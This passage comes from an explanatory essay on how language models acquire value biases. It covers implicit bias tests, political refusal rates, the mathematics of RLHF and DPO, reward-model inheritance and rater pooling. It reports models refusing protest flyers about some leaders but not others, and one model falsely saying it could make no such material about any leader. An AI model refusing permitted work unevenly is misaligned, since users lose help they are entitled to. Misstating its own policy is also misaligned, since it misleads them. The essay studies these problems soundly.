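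In the second test, the model makes a decision. For example, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. This comes close to a value bias, because opinions about the proper roles of men and women differ between societies. A single answer doesn't necessarily look sexist, since somebody has to lead each workshop.

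Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. The average bias, calculated from their test statistics, was 0.42 standard deviations for the word lists and 0.22 for the decisions. The second figure corresponds to about 61% of decisions going against the disadvantaged group, where 50% would be even. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a somewhat larger effect from an adapted version of the test in clinical settings, where 66.4% of valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern. In one case, ChatGPT-4o judged that John, who was white, would stick to his treatment better than Marcus, who was Black, although the prompt said nothing about either patient's behaviour.

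In Bai and colleagues' experiments, safeguards led the models to refuse about 20% of the decisions, most often those involving guilt or weapons, but none of the word lists. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any. Replacing human raters with an AI judge would therefore not necessarily solve the problem of recognizing bias.

GPT-4 was much less biased when it could say yes or no to one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. In the yes-or-no format, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Tam's objection to forced choices applies here too, since the main tests offer no way to treat both people alike, although real hiring decisions don't either. Bai and colleagues also found that stronger word associations went with more biased decisions in GPT-4. Each point of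 word bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed.

Covert bias can fall in newer models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the models reason first. The scores below are averages over all 15.

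| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result compares two different models, and Llama's reasoning came only from an instruction to think step by step, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The Claude result is better controlled, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of "cause", which often appears next to words like "damage". This suggests that reasoning helps some models detect a stereotype in a word list, so that their training against open prejudice can take effect.

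Apsel and Jones also describe a long-running dispute about what such tests measure. Psychologists used to treat implicit bias in people as a hidden attitude, but many now think it largely reflects which words and groups occur together in the world around them. On that view, a high score shows that a model has absorbed a common association. The decision tests provide better evidence than the word lists of whether the association affects what users receive.

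### When avoidance takes a side

A developer might respond to this bias by making the model more cautious. The model could tell the user with the job offer that only they can decide, instead of recommending anything. Though it sounds neutral, this answer treats the move as one person's choice, so it favors individual choice even if the user's family expects to settle such matters together.

Refusals can also be politically biased. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, with money from a trust that Meta funded but does not control. In March 2026 it asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no laws against criticising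 the authorities or hardly enforce them, while the other five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish such criticism. The Board ran each prompt five times, in English, from an address in Australia.

The models refused 14% of these requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimates that restrictive laws multiplied the odds of refusal by 8.6 (confidence interval 2.8 to 27.1). The interval is wide, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

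Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand. It sometimes said it could not make such material about any political leader, even though it did so for Trump. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group, so the difference is not inevitable. For several other models, the Board's text and its table on Taiwan give conflicting refusal rates, so the overall gap is more reliable than any ranking of companies.

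The models refused to give political opinions 41% of the time for both restrictive and freer governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so they did not seem to favor the restrictive ones. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about freer governments. A government that makes protest dangerous can therefore receive less criticism, even from a model that rates it poorly.

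Caution justifies some of this. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, and a model usually can't tell who will carry the flyer. The Board argues that the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and that a protester in Brisbane might get less help. But the first line of its flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Bangkok. Nearly all the models refused flyers more often than limericks, as one would expect if they were responding partly to physical danger.

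Danger to the user can't explain the whole pattern, though. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the places that punish criticism. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other freer places. Political sensitivity seems to matter too. A model could also address the danger by warning the user about the law and then helping.

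The argument from local law is weaker still when the user is in another country. The Board considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with international human rights law, and notes that social media companies sometimes block material only in the country whose law forbids it. A model that refuses to criticise Thai leaders wherever the user is applies Thai law to users in Australia. Companies may still have good reasons to obey a law within the country that passed it, but doing so would require a rule based on the user's location, not the leader's nationality.

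The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. Training text, safety training and deliberate company policy could all have contributed. Governments could influence the training text without planning to influence AI. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the Nature study of state media found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to shape chatbots' answers.

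## Why does the pretrained model's leaning survive preference training?

Unlike a filter on insults, preference training provides information about which polite answers are better, so it could correct a lean that the model acquired earlier. It often doesn't, partly because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and partly because the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model and has its own lean.

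### The solution of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over every possible answer $y$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

As before, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) finds the best solution by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

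$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all the answers. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]+\beta\ln Z$. Training cannot affect the second term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best solution. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same formula, so it describes the ideal result of DPO as well as RLHF.

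*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. Where the evidence does not favour either of two answers, the prior decides between them. The total $Z$ cancels when we compare two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

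The final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$.

The model in the filtering example initially favored the job abroad in 60% of its answers and staying in 25%, and the other 15% were insults. Suppose the reward model scores the two polite answers equally and the insult one point lower. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that one-point difference divides the insult's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, reducing its probability to about 0.0008%. The same formula leaves the ratio between the polite answers at 2.4 to 1, because the reward model scores them equally, so they end up at 71% and 29% and the lean toward the job abroad survives.

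To balance the two polite answers, the reward for staying would have to be higher by $\beta\ln 2.4$, which is about 0.09 points. That is a small gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to raters choosing the advice to stay about 52% of the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the solution directly in terms of the proportion of raters, $\alpha$, who prefer answer $a$:

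$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table applies this to the example and shows, for a weak penalty and a strong one, the share of polite answers that recommend staying. Before training, that share was 29%.

| Raters who prefer the advice to stay | Result with β = 0.1 | Result with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
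| 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 52% | 48% | 31% |
| 55% | 76% | 34% |
| 71% | More than 99.9% | About 50% |

With a strong penalty, the starting lean survives even when a clear majority of raters favor the other side. With a weak one, it survives only where raters are almost evenly split or their choices are unrelated to the advice. A weak penalty also exaggerates small majorities. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets expressed nearly the same values, so the case in the top row is probably common in practice.

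If half the raters would stay and half would go, a model that reflected them would recommend each option half the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that standard RLHF does not produce this even split, even with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, because the Kullback–Leibler penalty passes on the starting model's bias. They also show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with others from the same broad family does not solve the problem.

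### Stopping short of the solution

Real training only approximates this solution, so stopping early leaves some of the leaning in place even when the solution would correct it. More training won't remove a leaning that the solution itself contains, as in the top row of the table. Xiao and colleagues make this point about early stopping, which they say OpenAI appears to have used to limit bias.

Preference training can fall far short of the ideal. Chen and colleagues measured how often models gave a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected. Tulu 2 7B, a model trained with DPO, did so for 53% of pairs after a correction for length. Perfect training would have achieved about 97% at a typical setting of $\beta$.

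Chen and colleagues then trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the run they describe in most detail, they tracked 1,000 training pairs for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. By the time the model performed best on held-out data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. It mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

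The DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces, helps explain this. It starts at about 0.693 for every pair. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the rejected answer is at the start. The ranking is corrected only once the loss falls to

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the rejected answer is 2.4 times as likely as the preferred one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss has to fall only to 0.65 for the two to become equally likely. But the probabilities of two long texts can differ by enormous factors, even if the model gives the two kinds of advice almost equally often. If $c$, the natural log of that factor, is 20, the loss has to fall to 0.13. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

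These were small, older models, and how a model ranks two fixed texts is an imperfect guide to what it recommends in its own answers. RLHF may do better because it trains on fresh answers from the model. But as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, such training makes changes mainly where the model already places probability. If a model recommends staying in only 1% of its answers and training samples answers to a prompt in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups will contain no advice to stay. Training would then rarely reinforce that advice, even if the reward model rated it highly.

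### Removing the penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty, mainly when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. The paper contrasts this with RLHF, which aims to change behaviour without moving the model too far. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one.

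Such resets weaken the penalty without restoring balance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if each phase reaches its ideal solution, the result after $i$ phases is the same as that of a single phase with $\beta$ divided by $i$. Even small differences in reward then have large effects, but two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio through every reset.

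Without a penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. If two answers tie for the highest reward, every split between them is equally good, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect-scoring model closest to the starting one in KL divergence. If both polite answers pass and the insult fails, that model is the clean filter, with its ratio of 2.4 to 1.

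Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a less stable result. In their simplified model of training, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. When two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger boost. In the running example, with a reward of 1 for either polite answer and 0 for the insult, this equation takes the ratio from 2.4 to more than 6 by the time insults have fallen from 15% to 1%.

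The results differ because the two groups idealise training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a series of complete reweightings, which leave the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. Sinha and colleagues treat it as a series of small gradient steps, whose size depends on how common each answer already is. Real training on long texts matches neither idealisation exactly, but neither favours the rarer answer. When the rewards are equal, removing the penalty therefore preserves the model's initial leaning or strengthens it.

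### Reward models inherit values too

The reward can reflect more than the raters' choices, because in practice the reward model is a neural network with earlier training. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often create it by taking the language model after supervised fine-tuning and adding a layer that outputs a score. A reward model built this way starts with what the language model has learned about the world, and the human comparisons only adjust it.

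Researchers already knew that reward models have stylistic biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked instead for values inherited from pretraining.

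Researchers tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing in one word, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. Each reward model scored possible one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships with others.

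When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each group gave certain words high scores regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart.

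A second dictionary covered five moral themes. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction in both versions of the question, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

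Christian and colleagues also found each model's ten highest-scoring answers in the vocabulary the models share. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. The experiment did not compare either group with a human population.

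### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

The ten public reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base models. To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the underlying language models and compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The pattern matched that of the reward models in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

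They then used the solution of the RLHF objective in reverse. (Christian and colleagues write $\beta$ the other way round, multiplying the reward by it and dividing the penalty by it, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means a weak penalty.) In the notation used above, rearranging the solution gives

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

This means that we can treat any two models as if one were the result of training the other, and work out which reward would have produced the change. In practice, the ratio gives extreme values for junk words that neither model would ever say, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

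$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a word. To test the score, a copy of Gemma was trained to favour ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the score identified all ten.

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of small models, although this two-word comparison used only one prompt.

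### How much preference data removes the difference?

To test whether human comparisons could overcome the inherited lean, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They used the Skywork dataset, which contained about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps.

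On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families" and "marriages". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained.

The source of the comparisons had little effect, but the number did. It took about 100,000 to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma.

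Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Christian and colleagues added a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based model did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on Skywork, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. They also found a striking gap between two reward models that another team had built on Llama and Gemma with more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on that much data would fail to close the gap.

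Christian and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiment, and training the whole network might have removed more of the difference. The models they trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, though the ten public models had up to 27 billion. Agency and communion are just two dimensions of value, and reducing bias on many dimensions at once might require more data.

Nearly all the answers were also single words. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "family" won't necessarily score advice to take a job abroad above advice to stay with one's parents. Some of the same researchers had earlier found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), still far shorter than ordinary advice. Christian and colleagues did not use the reward models to train language models, so the effect on finished models is an inference from how RLHF works.

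The solution of the objective shows why even a small inherited lean could matter. Suppose raters have no preference between the two polite answers, but the reward model gives the advice to take the job 0.05 points more because of its own starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio in favour of the job rises from 2.4 to about 4. Halving $\beta$ loosens the tie to the starting model but doubles the effect of the reward gap, and the ratio becomes 6.5. A weaker penalty therefore can't correct a lean that the reward model shares. (The 0.05 is invented, since Christian and colleagues report differences in rank and not in points of reward.)

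### Differences that persist in the trained models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, provide some of the missing evidence about finished models. They worked at the same time as Christian and colleagues but followed language models through preference training and studied a different conflict of values, between honesty and kindness.

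In their test, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker, who privately gives it between one and five stars, has to choose one of eight phrases to describe it. One choice for a bad cake is "not amazing", which is gentler than saying it was terrible. Murthy and colleagues fitted the models' choices to an existing psychological model of polite speech, in which the speaker values each phrase $u$ according to

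$$U(u)=\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}}(u)$$

The three weights $\omega$ measure how much the speaker cares about conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. Another number, $\phi$, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

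Murthy and colleagues started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, followed by preference training with either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Similarly, the gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models narrowed early and then stabilised.

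Training on UltraFeedback did increase the weight the models put on information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, increased the weight they put on the listener's feelings. But with both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen still put more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama did. The two models started from different values, and training on the same data shifted both without making them converge.

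The exception was $\phi$, which ended near 0.7 under PPO for all four combinations of model and dataset. Under DPO, it ended close to 1 for Qwen and remained more balanced for Llama. The convergence under PPO may be due to a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, since the KL coefficient was only 0.001, compared with a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO. However, the two settings aren't strictly comparable, because they apply to rewards on different scales. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. Sharing a reward model could have moved both language models towards the same balance.

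The other differences between the models persisted even after fine-tuning on the same answers, which qualifies the finding in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. One pass through general-purpose data may simply have taught the models little about how to criticise a cake. Murthy and colleagues also can't say whether the differences between Qwen and Llama arose in pretraining or in the developers' own post-training, because both models had already been through both stages. Christian and colleagues did check the pretrained versions, so their study is stronger evidence that part of the lean was there before any human feedback.

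## How does human feedback add values of its own?

Human feedback could bias even a model that started without a bias. Raters judge answers by their own values and by the instructions of the company that pays them. Training then reduces their choices to one score per answer, which can misrepresent the values of both the raters and the users.

### Who gives the feedback

The contractors whose feedback trained InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the contractors' preferences were not independent of OpenAI's.

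Instructions to raters can affect a model in ways nobody intended. OpenAI told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it. An instruction to respect the user's independence might similarly tilt advice towards taking a job abroad over staying near ageing parents, even if no rater had a view on that choice.

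Raters can express a preference only on the prompts they see, and these also came from a narrow group, OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards their contacts.

Other early projects also relied on small groups. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI project, reports a voluntary survey of 21 labellers, who had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI hired 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data. The raters for the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested were mainly North American.

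Less is known about recent practice. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents about six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, released up to August 2025. The companies mostly explained how annotators compared answers. They gave few details of how they chose and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. The recent documents were the least open. Chalkidis also found that developers increasingly train on text written by models, which makes it even harder to trace a preference back to a person.

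A more varied group of raters would not by itself reveal where people disagree. OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each, because using more would have cost too much.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose raters compare two answers to the user with the job offer. Answer A recommends taking the job, and answer B recommends staying for now. For 60% of the raters both are good advice, with A worth 1 and B worth 0.9. The other 40% come from families that would see leaving as abandonment, and for them B is worth 1 and A is worth nothing. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But B has the higher average value:

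$$\bar u(A)=0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.60,\qquad \bar u(B)=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times1=0.94$$

The comparisons record which answer each person chose and not how much it mattered to them.

This outcome depends on raters being consistent. People with only a slight preference may often choose the answer they like less, by mistake or on a whim. If the 40% always choose B, the other 60% have to choose A more than five times in six for A to keep its majority. Inconsistency can therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, but developers can't rely on it.

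The Bradley–Terry model converts A's 60% win rate into a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. One rater who slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently would produce the same win rate as two camps of raters, one that always chooses A and one that never does. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

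$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. Comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often.

The Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote when there are two answers, but adding a third can change which of the first two wins, even if everyone still ranks those two in the same order. Suppose answer C tells the user to turn the job down for good. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. B then gets the highest Borda score, although 60% prefer A to B.

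| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B: stay for now | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| C: turn it down for good | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

B now gets the highest reward, although A still beats it 60 to 40. The choice of answers to compare therefore affects which values are rewarded most. In the standard method, the model itself writes those answers, so any bias it already has can influence the result.

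Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's judgements differ only by random noise that is similar for every answer, a reward model trained on the pooled judgements generally ranks answers by their average value. Pooling misleads when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer applicants badly.

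Giving more weight to strong feelings could let a group with extreme preferences dominate. It would also require more information than comparisons provide, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking by average value. Raters, like voters in a Borda election, may also be able to shift the result in their favour by misreporting their preferences.

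Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling in real data, using reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model isn't given the instruction that applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on the helpfulness comparisons did so 52.4% of the time. Training on both gave 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked to make. The conflict here came from two different instructions, but a reward model would blend the judgements of two cultures in the same way.

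### From a majority to near-unanimity

The language model's training can then exaggerate the majority. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the solution of the RLHF objective depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. With a 60/40 split and $\beta$ at 0.1,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 57.7$$

The model therefore recommends the job 98.3% of the time. The figure falls to 69% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and it matches the raters' 60% only when $\beta$ is 1. The pretrained model in this example has no bias and the reward model has no error, but the 40% who care most about the question almost never get the advice they would choose.

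Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They attribute it mainly to a lopsided starting model, because an answer that starts with a probability near zero stays there unless its reward is very high. In an appendix, they say a small $\beta$ can also cause collapse. They think this effect may be weaker in practice, because reward models often overfit their training data, so their scores may be on the wrong scale, and $\beta$ can partly correct for that.

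Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unlikely answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\ln\pi(y)\big],\qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

Neither the starting model nor $\beta$ appears in the solution. A reward gap of ln 1.5 gives A and B a ratio of exactly 60 to 40.

The bonus also encourages nonsense, since nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense and reward models can't score them reliably. In one sample answer, a Llama model trained this way mostly repeated the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This makes the text readable again, but it also means that which answers get the bonus depends on the starting model.

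They tested this version on two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, and measured how far each model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The Llama result used a $\beta$ of 1, and at 0.1 the best improvement was about 13%. In the Llama run that reached 1.57, the answers became more than twice as long, and their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to protect minority answers. Preference matching is also designed to match the reward model's preferences, so it would preserve any bias the reward model picked up from its raters or its own pretraining.

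### Training on uneven opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how real training treats divided opinions by controlling the division. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues behind *ALIGN*.) It used OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans gave opposing answers. The three pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

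For each pair, they built eleven training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used half the questions for training, in 25 rewordings each, and kept the other half for testing. They then trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Every stage before the last used balanced data, so any imbalance came from the final stage.

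Their agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. Amplification is how much further this score lies from 50% than the training data does. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. A model that always gave the more common group's answer would average 25 points over the eight uneven mixtures that contain both groups' answers.

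The table averages the published results over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, every path amplified the imbalance on average. Only one of the 45 results went the other way, for Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. On the other questions, the models still moved towards the more common group, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data, so a negative number there means a weaker lean than in the training set.

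Part of the amplification arises because the score counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly would be scored as giving the more common answer every time. Liu and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they used the full probabilities, but the order of the paths could change. The amplification is therefore better established than the differences between the rows.

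GRPO's weak amplification is surprising because the researchers used it without a KL penalty. Without that penalty, the best strategy in theory is to give the majority's answer every time. The researchers' explanation is that GRPO learns from differences in reward among eight sampled answers. If the model is already confident, all eight tend to agree, so GRPO has little to learn from, whichever group's answer the model has settled on.

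Liu and colleagues reduced the amplification by training and testing the models with a written chain of reasoning before each answer. The models still acquired the lean, but their agreement scores roughly followed the mixture in the data. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning to justify answers that the researchers supplied, so the result may not hold for models that learn to reason in other ways.

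### Undoing a lean, and passing it on

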